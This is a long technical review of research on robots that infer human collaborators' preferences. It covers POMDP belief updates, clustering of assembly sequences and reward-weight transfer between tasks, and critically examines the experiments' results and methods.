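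After each robot action a and observation o, the robot updates its belief b:

b′(y′) = η O(x′, y′, a, o) Σ T_x(x, y, a, x′) T_y(x, y, a, x′, y′) b(y)

The sum runs over the possible old types y. T_x is the probability that the box ends up in state x′, and T_y is the probability that the partner's type is then y′. O is the probability of the observation if the partner's type is y′, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the type never changes and the box moves the same way for every type, the formula reduces to multiplying each type's old probability by O, then rescaling.

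The preprint describes an early version of the box task with two types of worker, those who refinished the left side first and those who refinished the right side first. Suppose that a left-first worker's hand moves left in 70% of observations and right in 30%, and that a right-first worker's hand does the reverse. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Observed hand movement | Left-first: old belief × probability | Right-first: old belief × probability | New belief in left-first |
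|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 30% |
| Left | 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 50% |
| Left | 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 70% |
| Left | 0.70 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 84% |

Something similar happened in the group's demonstration. The worker first moved right, and the robot's belief that its partner was a right-first type rose, but the robot stayed still. When the worker then turned left, the belief shifted, and the robot brought the box over once it was confident enough.

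### When to stop waiting

The rewards determine how confident the robot must be before it moves the box. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that presenting the correct side earns 10 points, presenting the wrong side loses 20, and each further observation loses 1. When the robot is 50% sure of the correct side, moving the box would lose 5 points on average. At 70%, moving it would gain 1 point on average, but waiting for the right moment to move it would gain 2.9. At 84%, moving gains 5.3 points and waiting only 5.0, so the robot should move. If the penalty for mistakes were smaller, it should move sooner.

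Ong and colleagues store such a policy as lists of numbers, with a separate set for each visible state. Each list gives the long-run value of starting with a particular action for each possible type. In this example, the list for "present the left side" is (10, −20). The robot multiplies each value by its current belief in that type, adds the results for each list, and takes the action with the highest total. This is quick enough to do while the person is working.

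Most of the computation takes place beforehand. Nikolaidis and colleagues used a planner that Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008) introduced in *SARSOP*. The planner saves time by concentrating on the beliefs that a robot could reach while acting well. In the example, a robot that starts at 50% and moves the box as soon as it is 84% sure of either type can hold only five beliefs: 16%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 84%, so it doesn't need a plan for any others. The solution is approximate, but according to the preprint, the planner can handle problems with hundreds of thousands of states.

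### The box-finishing experiment

In the 2015 experiment, an ABB industrial robot held a box while a person refinished one of its surfaces with a brush. The box began slightly rotated and off-centre, and the robot had to bring it into a comfortable position. Fifteen people provided the demonstrations. Another 36 took part in the experiment itself, each working from four positions: middle-left, far-left, middle-right and far-right. Their instructions were to refinish the left surface from the two left-hand positions and the right surface from the other two.

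Each participant worked under three conditions. Under manual control, they told the robot aloud how to move. In the hand-coded condition, an expert had studied the demonstrations, divided them into four types by final position and written a reward function for each type, revising it until the robot behaved satisfactorily. In the learned condition, the program grouped the demonstrations and learned the reward functions. It also found four types, which differed in whether the box went left or right and in whether the robot tilted and lowered it. The hand-coded and learned conditions used the same kind of planner. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions across participants.

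Participants wore a glove that eight cameras tracked. The program averaged the hand's position over short intervals and registered an action when two successive averages differed enough. A brushing motion ended the task.

Two participants left a page of the questionnaire blank. To keep the six possible orders of conditions balanced, the researchers randomly removed one participant from each of the four unaffected groups and analysed the remaining 30.

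### What participants thought of the robot

Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned policy than when they controlled it with spoken commands (p < 0.01, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time). The hand-coded policy had the same advantage over manual control. Beating manual control on this measure is a modest achievement, because a robot that waits for commands has little opportunity to anticipate anything.

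Comparing the two automatic conditions is a better test of the learning. Participants rated the robot's intelligence, accuracy, anticipation, trustworthiness and smoothness of movement similarly in both, according to a test for equivalence. So the program did about as well as an expert tuning the rewards by hand, and it saved that labour.

Participants also found the robot more responsive with the learned policy than with the hand-coded one (p = 0.01 in the main text and results table, p < 0.01 in the abstract). The paper does not report average ratings, which would show how large the effect was. Responsiveness ratings did not differ significantly between the learned policy and manual control (p = 0.20).

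Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute the advantage in responsiveness to the clustering, since their program grouped whole sequences while the expert looked only at where the box ended up. That may be right, but the two conditions also had different reward functions. An experiment combining the expert's groups with learned rewards could separate the two explanations.

### Time saved and time lost

The learned policy had the shortest average times, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant.

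| Condition | Completion time in seconds (standard deviation) | Idle time in seconds (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 102.8 (8.33) | 85.2 (8.3) |
| Hand-coded policy | 111.4 (8.85) | 92.9 (7.67) |
| Manual control | 107.4 (33.0) | 89.8 (33.7) |

People spent about five-sixths of the time waiting in every condition. The robot's movements evidently took up most of the session, so better anticipation could help mainly by eliminating unnecessary movements.

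Times varied much more under manual control. Some participants quickly found a short series of commands, while others took many unnecessary steps. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that predictable times make production easier to plan. A factory might therefore value the learned policy even if it saved no time on average.

The researchers then compared the positions separately, an analysis they had not planned. At the far-left position, a few horizontal movements were enough to bring the box within comfortable reach, and manual control was significantly faster than the learned policy. The learned policy was significantly faster at the far-right and middle-left positions. However, the researchers write that people struggled with manual control at the middle-right and far-right positions, then report tests for middle-left and far-right, so one of the "middle" labels is probably a mistake.

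The abstract mentions only the positions where the learned policy was faster. It omits the far-left position, where the policy was slower, although that result is the clearest of the three (t = −6.65, versus 3.16 and 3.39). These results suggest that automatic positioning helps when a person would have trouble working out the commands and hinders when the commands are obvious. *Improving through Interaction* cites earlier studies to support the claim that adapting to clusters of users makes assembly more efficient, but for this finishing task the claim holds only at some positions.

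Several participants preferred to stay in control, and some complained that the robot made unnecessary movements in both automatic conditions. Others were glad to stand still and let the robot do the work. One said that under manual control she "had to think how to rotate the box". People who took longer under manual control tended to like it less (r = −0.58). This correlation accounts for about a third of the variation in preference, and it does not establish that people disliked manual control because they were slow. Still, it suggests that a robot might do well to offer manual control to people who are good at it. The four types describe only where the box should go, so the robot had no way to represent a participant's wish to be in control.

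### Were the preferences personal?

None of the 36 participants had contributed demonstrations, so they were all new to the robot. But its task was easier than that suggests, because what they wanted depended largely on where the experimenters had told them to stand. Someone at the far right who had to refinish the right surface needed the box on the right, whatever their personal tastes. Nemlekar and colleagues, including Nikolaidis himself, later described the task as simple and said the robot's final position largely encoded the preferences.

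In the early version of the task, the worker could choose which side to refinish first, so the order reflected a preference. In the 2015 experiment, the instructions determined the order. The same person worked from all four positions and so presumably passed through several "types" in one session. The hidden variable was therefore closer to a person's location than to any lasting trait.

It also depended heavily on what people could reach. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) treats what a partner is able to do as a capability, separate from preference. On this view, part of what the robot inferred in the box task was a capability. To test whether the robot could recognise personal preferences, the researchers would have needed several people to stand in the same place, work on the same surface and want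 the box in different positions.

The experiment also had no condition in which the robot followed a single policy for everyone, so we cannot tell how much the types contributed. We also cannot tell how much was lost through uncertainty about the types, because there was no condition in which the experimenters told the robot where the person was standing.

The drilling task in the preprint is better evidence that people fall into types. All 18 participants did the same job and chose when the robot should drill. The researchers left out one person at a time, learned the types from the other 17 and classified the person left out from three demonstrated sequences. They found the same two types every time, and the classifications matched an expert's labels in 96.5% of cases on average. However, the two types were easy to tell apart, and each new person had to give three demonstrations before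 the robot could classify them. In the box experiment, the robot had to recognise the type during the work.

It could do so partly because the researchers had written the observation model themselves. This model, the function O in the belief update, links what the robot sees to the partner's type. In the preprint, it was a bell-shaped distribution over the position of the worker's hand for each type, with a centre and spread the researchers chose. The program therefore learned what each type of worker wanted, but not how to recognise each type. In a new workplace, someone would have to write this function again, and a worker with unusual movements might not fit it.

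Later work shows that a program can learn this part too. In *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration*, Zheng, Wu and Lin (2018) recorded hand and steering-wheel movements in a driving simulator and used a program to learn both the number of hidden states and how to recognise them. But they left the reward function to the designer, whereas Nikolaidis and colleagues had learned it. The hidden states in the driving study also described momentary activities, such as turning or answering a phone, rather than lasting differences between drivers.

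### Workers who change or fit no type

Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that a person keeps the same type throughout a demonstration. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) observe that most research on inferring people's intentions makes a similar assumption, although people often change their minds mid-task. In the invented left-first example, if the robot has seen five more movements to the left than to the right, it assigns a 98.6% probability to the left-first type. If the worker then switches sides, the robot must see six movements to the right before the right-first type becomes more probable. If T_y allowed a 5% chance of a switch at each step, three would be enough. The formula can therefore accommodate changes of mind, but someone has to estimate how often they happen.

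Another assumption is that the robot's behaviour does not affect the person's. In their 2017 summary, Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the person as the leader and the robot as an assistant that follows the person's preference. But if the robot presents the left side by mistake and the worker starts on it anyway, the robot will count this as evidence that the worker wanted the left side first, and may repeat the mistake with more confidence.

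A new worker might also fit none of the known types, since a sample of fifteen demonstrators can easily leave out an uncommon way of working. The robot's probabilities always add up to 100% across the types on its list, so it can become confident in the closest type even when the fit is poor. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest, as future work, that the robot start with the policy for the worker's general type and then refine it for the individual as they work together.

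A worker's type, even if correctly identified, may be of little use in another job. Tisnikar and colleagues place the 2015 study among methods that express preferences as rewards, and note that most preferences learned this way are specific to one task and transfer poorly. A robot could not use the four types of box position to work out how the same people like to build a bookcase, where a type has to describe a long sequence of choices.

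## Predicting the next action of people left out of the data

A few types might also be enough to describe how people do a longer job, such as building a bookcase. To test this, researchers leave out one person at a time and learn the types from everyone else, as in the drilling study. The person left out stands in for a worker the robot has never met. The researchers predict each of that person's steps, then average the results over everyone.

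If the predictions for left-out people are good, workers' sequences must overlap enough for some workers' actions to help predict others'. Researchers who leave out recordings instead of people, as in the Pittsburgh taxi study, can't draw this conclusion.

A recorded person cannot react to a robot. Suppose the program predicts that the builder will pick up a shelf next, but in the recording the builder picks up a board. If a real robot had brought the shelf, the builder might have sent it back, or might have fitted it because it was already there. Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *TanCRAFT*, with a system that warns people who are about to put a puzzle piece in the wrong place. When they tested its predictions on recordings, they excluded the sessions with advance warnings because the warnings had changed where people meant to put the pieces.

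### From actions to events

Nemlekar and colleagues recruited 20 people for the bookcase study, and 18 finished the job. Each recording has 32 time steps, one for each connection. Before connecting, the builder either fetched some parts or fetched nothing, and the program has to predict which. The researchers took the division into primary and secondary actions from *Preference-Based Assistance Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration Tasks*, by Grigore, Roncone and colleagues (2018).

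Many differences between builders don't matter to a robot that fetches parts. One person may fit the top shelf first and another the bottom shelf, but both need a shelf. The researchers therefore group consecutive connections that need the same parts into an event. In a workshop version of the paper, Nemlekar and colleagues write the rule for continuing an event as

sᵢ ⊆ {s_a, …, s_(i−1)}

Here sᵢ is the set of parts fetched just before connection i, and a is the first connection in the event. A connection belongs to the current event if it needs only kinds of parts that the builder has already fetched during that event. For example, a builder fetches a long board and a short board, joins them, then fetches another short board and joins that. Both connections belong to the same event. If the builder then fetches a shelf, a new event begins.

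Described this way, the recordings look much more alike. Six of the 18 builders joined all the boards, then attached the connectors, then fitted the shelves. Five others shared a second order of events and three shared a third, so 14 builders had the same order as at least two others.

### Grouping people at two levels

Grouping the builders requires a measure of how much two sequences differ. The usual edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. "Boards, shelves" is then two edits away from "shelves, boards", just as it is from any pair of completely different events.

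Nemlekar and colleagues replaced substitution with a shift, which moves an event into an empty neighbouring position. Swapping the two events now takes three edits: delete "boards", shift "shelves" forward and insert "boards" after it. Replacing both events takes four, a deletion and an insertion for each. People who do the same things in a different order therefore count as more alike than people who do different things.

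The program starts with each person in a separate group and keeps merging the two closest groups until the distance between them exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that gave compact, well-separated groups. For the order of events, this produced three groups.

The program then clusters people again within each event, this time by the order in which they fetched parts. Among the people who attached all the shelves in a row, it separated those who fastened one side at a time from those who fastened both sides of each shelf.

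The second level keeps information that plain clustering can lose. Suppose one builder does the boards before the shelves, while two others start with the shelves but fasten them in different ways. Clustering individual actions might put all three in separate groups, even though the two who start with the shelves need the same parts, including the boards they will attach the shelves to. The first builder already has the boards and needs only shelves at that stage.

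### Recognising a new person's type

When a new person starts work, the program uses Bayes' rule to estimate their type from the events so far:

P(type | opening) ∝ P(opening | type) × P(type)

P(type) is the proportion of recorded people in that type. P(opening | type) is the proportion of that type's members whose events matched the new worker's up to this step. In an invented example, 18 recorded people fall into types with 8, 6 and 4 members, of whom 4, 6 and 0 respectively began as the new worker did.

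| Type | P(type) | P(opening given type) | Product | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (8 people) | 8/18 | 4/8 | 4/18 | 0.4 |
| Second (6 people) | 6/18 | 6/6 | 6/18 | 0.6 |
| Third (4 people) | 4/18 | 0/4 | 0 | 0 |

The sizes of the types cancel out, so only the number of people who began the same way matters. The robot picks the second type, although the first is larger.

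A worker whose opening matches nobody's scores zero for every type. Nemlekar and colleagues break ties at random, so the robot would presumably guess. A worker with an unusual order of events is also likely to stay unmatched, because every later comparison includes the opening. If the program instead gave each type the same small chance of producing an unfamiliar opening, it would guess based on the sizes of the types (44%, 33% and 22%), which would be better than guessing at random.

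Unmatched workers could be common in less constrained tasks, such as the one in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, where people also differed in the order of their activities. Grouping actions into events makes matches more likely, but only where the robot can ignore the differences between people.

The program also treats the most probable type as certain. It brings the same part whether that type has a probability of 60% or 99%, whereas the robot in the box-finishing experiment could wait for more evidence. The program then uses the chosen type to infer which event is under way, so a mistake about the type can cause a mistake about the event. Nemlekar and colleagues suggest that a future version could use its confidence to decide when to ask the person.

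### How accurate the predictions were

At each step, the program used the held-out person's real actions so far, including any it had predicted wrongly, to predict what the robot should bring next. The last column of the table converts the average accuracy into errors per bookcase.

| Method | Accuracy | Errors in 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering by individual connections | 0.693 | 9.8 |
| Clustering by order of events | 0.796 | 6.5 |
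| Clustering at both levels | 0.820 | 5.8 |

Both improvements were statistically significant (p = 0.004 for events, p = 0.03 for the second level), but the second level prevented less than one error per bookcase. It helped only after step 18, when people began to differ in how they attached the shelves.

These accuracies look less impressive compared with a simple rule. If the builder fetches each of the 17 parts once, at most 17 of the 32 steps need a delivery, so a robot that always predicted "bring nothing" would be right at least 47% of the time. Nemlekar and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

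Their plain clustering was also a fairly weak baseline. It sorted people into only two groups, with a distance threshold of 63, when replacing all 32 connections would give a distance of 64. People in the same group could therefore have very little in common. It also compared whole sequences by edit distance, whereas the box-finishing study used transition tables.

Some errors came where people who had worked identically began to differ. Two participants, for example, followed the same sequence until step 12, and the accuracy of every method dropped there. A program given only past actions can't tell such people apart at that point. It could use other clues, such as where the person is looking, or ask the person.

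Other errors involved people who belonged to no cluster. The paper names four as examples, but one also appears in its list of five people with identical event orders, so the exact number is unclear. Even three would be a sixth of the participants. The reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points in accuracy between people, so a new worker might get much better or worse help than the average of 82% suggests.

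The test was not completely independent of the held-out people either. Nemlekar and colleagues based events on their observation that people like to do connections that need the same parts one after another, which they seem to have made from the same recordings. So each held-out person, though left out of the clusters, had probably contributed to the idea behind them. Testing the finished method on a second group of builders would avoid this problem.

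A larger group would also help find rare types. Nemlekar and colleagues estimate that most tasks have three to five types and that researchers need several people of each. *Robust Assembly Assistance Using Informed Tree Search with Markov Chains* (Gellert, Sorostinean and Pirvu, 2022) used data from 179 participants for a training station that suggests the next assembly step. Its aim was different, since a suggestion is meant to influence what the worker does. Collecting so many demonstrations for every new product would be expensive, which is one reason to try transferring a person's preferences from a shorter task, as Nemlekar and colleagues did in 2023.

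### An online game and a robot demonstration

To see whether the predictions would help people at work, Nemlekar and colleagues made an online game about assembling shelves. Twenty people first played it to provide demonstrations. They formed one group by order of events and two by how they connected the shelves, much like the groups in the real bookcase study.

The researchers then recruited 80 players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each was to play three times with help and three times without, and the researchers balanced which came first. They analysed data from the 52 players who completed every game and survey question. These players averaged 55.8 seconds with help and 66.9 without (p = 0.036). They also tended to agree that the help suited their preferences and reduced their effort.

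This is evidence that acting on the predictions saves time, but it doesn't show that learning preferences was necessary. A program that delivered parts in one fixed order might have saved as much time, but the experiment didn't include one. The 28 missing players are also a concern, because people who disliked the help may have been more likely to quit. Since all the demonstrators had the same order of events, the game tested only the second level of the method.

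COVID-19 restrictions prevented a full experiment with a robot, so the researchers gave a demonstration in which a Kinova robot arm brought bookcase parts to two participants. An experimenter entered each connection into the system by hand, and the program chose what the arm fetched next. The participants could stay at their workspace instead of walking to the storage area. But the researchers had told them to build the bookcase in two different ways, so the robot was recognising instructions rather than personal preferences. Nemlekar and colleagues also acknowledge that their model leaves out the robot's effect on the person.

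### Help that a recording does not show

The bookcase builders fetched their own parts, so their recordings show when a robot should have fetched them. Other kinds of help are harder to learn from someone working alone. A person who wants a chair leg held steady, for instance, can't demonstrate the robot's side of the job.

Grigore, Mangin and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Supportive Behaviors for Human-Robot Collaboration*, divide the learning into two stages. Their program first learns the structure of the task from many unlabelled sequences, using a hidden Markov model, in which each noisy observation comes from one of a limited number of hidden states, such as "attaching the first leg". Someone then labels a few sequences with the help the robot should give at each step. For each hidden state, the program estimates how often each kind of help is appropriate, giving more weight to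 labelled steps that probably belong to that state.

With 500 training sequences and a few labelled ones, the program made an average of two errors in a 12-step chair assembly. More hidden states can represent the task in greater detail but require more labels. When Grigore and colleagues reversed the order of the task's two main blocks, their best result was four errors.

Two errors in 12 steps is an accuracy of 83%, almost the same as in the bookcase study, but Grigore and colleagues generated all their sequences by computer from a single model of the chair task. A new sequence was another random draw from that model, so the experiment measures how many labels the method needs but does not measure differences between people.

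### People who repeat the job

Each bookcase builder gave only one demonstration, so we can't tell whether they would have done it the same way again. Chen (2023) collected repeated demonstrations for a master's thesis, *Learning Task Preferences from Real-World Data*. Seventeen people aged 19 to 82 each made five salads and five peanut butter and jelly sandwiches in a real kitchen.

Chen sorted the salads with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and learns to reconstruct it. The network reduced each sequence of actions to two numbers, and a clustering program found five groups. In one group, for example, people prepared the vegetables and then the dressing, while in another they worked on both in parallel. Ten of the 17 people stayed in the same group for all five salads, five mostly stayed in one, and two moved between three groups.

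In Chen's data, a person's salad belonged to the same group as their previous one in 53 of 68 cases, or 78%. The most common group accounted for 46% of all salads, so a person's previous salad was a much better guide to their next one than the most popular method was. However, these people made their salads in a single session, and Chen notes that people seldom repeat a task like this in real life. They may be less consistent from week to week.

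Chen also tested how well a program could predict the next action in making a salad. A single neural network for everyone was right 80.8% of the time. A mixture of experts, which has a separate network for each group and chooses between them, was right 94.9% of the time. This is a larger improvement than in the bookcase study, but it may not apply to new people. Chen trained the models on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, and does not say whether all of a person's salads were kept in the same set. If the data was split randomly, the training data included another salad by the same person for almost every test salad, so the program could have done well by recognising a familiar routine.

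One of the five groups contains only one participant's salads, which had no cheese or dressing. If Chen had left that person out, that group would not have existed, and the program would have had to use a model of people who cook differently.

Another part of the thesis comes closer to this situation. Chen used meta-learning, which trains a network on several kinds of example so that it can adapt quickly to a new kind. Chen trained the network on three of the groups and tested it on the other two, where its accuracy was 68.3%, lower than that of the single network for everyone. The two networks had different designs and test data, so the unfamiliar groups may not explain the whole difference, and Chen suspects that the way of testing was partly responsible. Chen proposes giving the models one extra demonstration from each individual, which would show how much one demonstration from a new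 person improves the predictions.

### Held-out people in recent work

Several experiments from 2026 test models on people left out of the training data, but the models predict movements or activities instead of the order of steps. In *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information in Human Motion* (2026), the researchers trained nine models of people's movement during daily tasks, each with one person left out. The median error rose only from 0.61 to 0.64 metres, so people's movements seem to have a lot in common.

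Recognising activities from body sensors appears to be harder. *Why Personalization Matters* (2026) covers human-robot assembly, using sensors that record muscle activity and motion, and describes tests on left-out people as underexplored. An earlier study recognised six handover activities with over 90% accuracy, but it trained and tested on the same six people. The 2026 system reached similar accuracy only when its training data also included the people it was tested on.

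The tangram study by Mokhtar and colleagues is closer to the bookcase problem, because people can place the pieces in any order. A tangram is a puzzle in which seven flat pieces make a figure. The researchers trained their system on 16 people and tested it on 20 others. It follows each piece with an overhead camera, predicts about a second of movement and checks whether the piece is heading for a part of the figure where it doesn't belong.

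In the recordings of new people, the system anticipated 77% of the mistakes, but only 45% of its warnings were correct. The best rival methods anticipated a similar or smaller share of the mistakes, and at most 28% of their warnings were correct. The system doesn't learn what order a person prefers, so these results show only that it can anticipate a new person's next placement from the movement of a piece.

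The same 20 people also used the system live. They made 4.90 mistakes per puzzle on average without feedback, 1.95 when the system warned them after a mistake and 0.90 when it warned them in advance. The system was still very useful even though its warnings were wrong more often than right in the recordings, probably because a false warning wastes little of the person's time. A robot that brings the wrong bookcase part wastes more, so it would need to be right more often to be worth having.

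## Experiments that carry one person's preferences to a new task

A robot can try to predict a new worker's steps without recordings of other people if the worker first demonstrates a short task, called the source task. The longer task in which the robot will help is the target task. A program learns the weights of the worker's reward function from the order of steps in the source task, then uses the same weights to predict the worker's order in the target task. Nobody has to demonstrate the target task, and the worker's preferences don't have to resemble anyone else's. But the method works only if the features describe what the worker cares about in both tasks.

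### A six-step job and a model airplane

Nemlekar and colleagues tested the idea on the model airplane in a study presented in 2022. Building the airplane took 17 steps and an average of 8.8 minutes. The source task had six steps and took 3.8 minutes.

The program scored both tasks with the six features described earlier, which cover keeping the same part or tool and doing physically or mentally hard steps early or late. The researchers chose the part and tool features because earlier studies had found that people try to minimise movement. They added the effort features after pilot studies in which some people started with the hard steps and others with the easy ones.

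A source task has to offer choices that reveal these weights, so the researchers included one step for each combination of high and low effort.

| | Low physical effort | High physical effort |
|---|---|---|
| Low mental effort | Screw in a short bolt | Screw in a long bolt |
| High mental effort | Thread a wire through three spacers | Thread a long wire through six spacers |

The two bolts need the same screwdriver, and two of the model's parts are each involved in at least two steps, so people could also choose whether to keep working with the same tool or part from one step to the next.

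Nineteen graduate students did both tasks, and the researchers balanced which task came first. They didn't tell the students that one task would be used to predict the other. Before each task, the students practised the steps in a random order and rated the effort of each one. So although the method needs no demonstration of the target task, it needs someone who knows the steps well enough to rate them. Such ratings are easy to get for a model airplane but harder to get for a satellite that a team will build only once.

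The ratings also tailor the predictions to each student. Some students did the steps of the source task in the same order, but no two students ended up with the same weights, because they had rated the steps differently.

### What the first study found

The program predicted 86.6% of the airplane steps correctly. Picking at random from the steps available at each point gave 54.3%, and using random weights for the six features gave 82.8%. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008). Over 17 steps, that is about 2.3 errors with the learned weights, 2.9 with random weights and 7.8 with random steps.

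Random weights therefore achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement over choosing steps at random. With random weights, the program still used the right features, the person's own effort ratings and the assumption that people plan the whole job. For example, four of the steps involve screwing on a propeller, and almost any positive weight on keeping the same tool favours doing them one after another. The program probably gets many steps right because most people dislike switching tools, which it doesn't need a source task to learn.

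The source task was most useful at the start, when the robot had not yet seen its partner do anything in the new task. Three first steps were possible, so random weights predicted the right one a third of the time, while the learned weights did so for 11 of the 19 students. This first prediction accounts for more than a third of the learned weights' total advantage over random weights.

Transfer can go wrong when the source task suggests a preference that the person doesn't have. One student liked to stay on the same part and to leave physically hard steps until the end, and the program correctly predicted 15 of this student's 17 steps. But the last three steps of the student's source task also happened to need more mental effort than the first three. The program treated this as a preference and wrongly predicted that the student would leave mentally hard steps until the end of the airplane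 task too.

The other student liked to do mentally demanding steps early, but left one of them, screwing on the propeller hub, until the end. Nemlekar and colleagues suspect the student was worried about breaking the propellers while working on the rest of the airplane. None of the six features represents fragility, and the source task involved nothing fragile, so no choice of weights could have expressed this reason.

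### Correcting the weights during the job

In 2023 Nemlekar and colleagues let the program correct itself as the person worked. At each step, it predicts the person's next action. If the prediction is wrong, the program combines the steps the person has taken so far with its forecast of the remaining ones. It treats these combined sequences as demonstrations and fits new weights to them by maximum-entropy inference.

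In an invented example, a worker can do four steps with efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in any order, and late effort is the only feature. Progress at the successive steps is 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. In the source task, this worker seemed to leave heavy steps until last, so the program predicts the order 1, 2, 3, 4, which has a late effort of 6.7. Instead, the worker starts with the heaviest step. The combined sequence is now 4, 1, 2, 3, with a late effort of 4.7. Someone who did not care about effort would average 5.0, so the new weight on late effort is slightly negative. The program now predicts that the worker will do the step with an effort of 3 next. With the old weight, it would have predicted the lightest step.

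The program forecasts the remaining steps with the same weights that have just predicted wrongly, which makes the correction smaller. If it filled in those steps at random, the late effort would average 4.0 and the weight would fall further. A smaller correction is useful when the worker has made a single exception, but not when the worker's preference has changed.

The researchers first tried the method on 20 simulated users with three features. When the users had the same preferences in both tasks, which is the ideal case for transfer, starting from transferred weights gave an accuracy of 0.73, only four percentage points above the 0.69 for random starting weights, with updating in both cases. When the users had opposite preferences in the target task, transferred weights gave no significant advantage, but they did no significant harm either, because updating raised the accuracy from 0.62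 to 0.69.

### The robot arm study

Eighteen graduate students then did the same two tasks with a real robot arm. Each completed the source task once, then built the airplane with both a proactive and a reactive robot, with the order balanced across students. The reactive robot stayed still until the student asked for parts on a screen. The proactive robot reached towards the parts for the predicted step and selected them on the screen, so the student only had to confirm.

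Students waited for the robot for an average of 174.3 seconds when it was proactive and 183.6 seconds when it was reactive (p < 0.001). The saving was consistent across students but small, about 5% of their idle time or half a second per step. The robot still had to wait for confirmation and then carry the parts over, so even perfect prediction could remove only part of the delay. Total time did not differ significantly, at 587.5 seconds with the proactive robot and 593.2 with the reactive one. Nemlekar and colleagues attribute this to large variation in how long the students, who were not skilled assemblers, spent on each step.

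The students' opinions of the two robots differed more than the times did. Fourteen of the 18 students preferred the proactive robot. On a seven-point scale, they rated its intelligence at 5.4 on average, against 3.4 for the reactive robot, and they also rated its contribution to the team higher. The difference in the combined rating for fluent teamwork narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). Trust did not differ, probably because both robots always asked before delivering a part and so never brought the wrong one.

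Some of this approval was for the screen, since students mentioned having fewer clicks and not having to remember what came next. A program that showed the predicted step without moving a robot arm might have pleased them almost as much. The study also had no condition in which the proactive robot started without the source task, so the idle time and ratings show the value of prediction but not of transfer.

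### How little the transfer adds

To separate the parts of the method, the researchers ran different versions of the program on the sequences they had recorded in the study.

| Version | Accuracy | Errors in 17 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred weights, updated during the job | 0.818 | 3.1 |
| Random starting weights, updated during the job | 0.792 | 3.5 |
| Transferred weights, never updated | 0.769 | 3.9 |

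Learning from the source task prevented less than half an error per airplane, a barely significant difference (p = 0.048). Updating during the new task prevented about 0.8 of an error (p = 0.015). A robot that skipped the source task and learned during the new task did slightly better than one that relied on the source task alone, but the paper does not report a test of that difference.

The students could also see the proactive robot's predictions on the screen. They had planned their order beforehand, but if any of them followed a suggestion instead of the plan, the recordings would be biased toward the version of the program that made it.

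Nemlekar and colleagues seem to overstate the importance of transfer when they conclude that transfer and updating are both critical for accurate predictions. The source task takes nearly four minutes, and the proactive robot saved about nine seconds of waiting per airplane. Even if the whole saving came from transfer, a worker would have to build about 25 airplanes to recover that time, and the researchers designed the method for products that a worker assembles only once. The source task would be more worthwhile for a job that lasts days, or if it served many jobs. These experiments tested neither case, and each study used a single target task.

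Without updating, the transferred weights were also less accurate than in the 2022 study (0.769 against 0.866), although the tasks and the six features were the same. In 2023, unlike in 2022, the students had to hand each tool back to the robot unless their next step needed it, so they often had to choose between keeping a tool and keeping a part. This may have made the order of their steps harder to predict from the source task, but the difference could also be due to chance, since both groups were small.

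### Asking about a missing feature

Updating the weights cannot help when the reward function lacks a feature that matters to the person. The 2023 program also measures how surprising an action is, by counting the steps between when the person did it and when the program predicted it. If the gap is at most three steps, the program only adjusts the weights. If it is larger, the program shows the person a list of candidate features, and the person indicates whether one of them affected the choice. The program adds a chosen feature to the reward function with a random weight, then fits all the weights again.

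The threshold spares the person constant questions and also improves predictions. In simulation, a program that added a feature after every error did worse than one that added a feature only after a big surprise, because the first program sometimes added features the users did not care about.

In the main study, the list included the space each part takes up. Seven of the 18 students said they had considered space, but it changed the order enough to trigger a question for only four of them. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up with 10 new students and moved "keeping the same part" from the six features to the list. They also let students keep their tools, which made staying on one part easier. Accuracy was 0.84 when the robot could ask and 0.71 when it could only update its weights (p = 0.006).

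That is 2.2 fewer errors per airplane, five times the reduction from the source task. Random weights also performed well in 2022, and together these results suggest that the right features matter more than the right starting weights. However, the researchers created the gap themselves by removing a feature they knew was important, and that feature was on the list of candidates. The list had no feature for fragility, which the student who worried about the propellers would have needed. For a new product, someone has to think of the candidate features and work out their values for every step.

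A person may also pay too little attention to a listed feature during a demonstration. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied this problem with a robot arm that carries a mug across a table. If a person keeps the mug upright in every demonstration but passes the laptop at a different distance each time, they may not care about the laptop or may not have been thinking about it. Their program looks for features that vary this much, names the one whose importance is unclear and requests more demonstrations.

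The researchers tested three ways for the robot to ask for new demonstrations, with 12 people who knew from the start that it should stay away from the laptop. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward. When it asked without explanation, or showed what it had learned before asking, the reward became slightly worse on average. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had told it which one to name.

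In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with pairwise comparisons of motions. The program keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and chooses pairs that differ mainly in the neglected features. With 12 new participants, this method gave a better reward after 10 questions than standard questioning did. Telling people which feature to look at improved the reward further and made the questions easier to answer.

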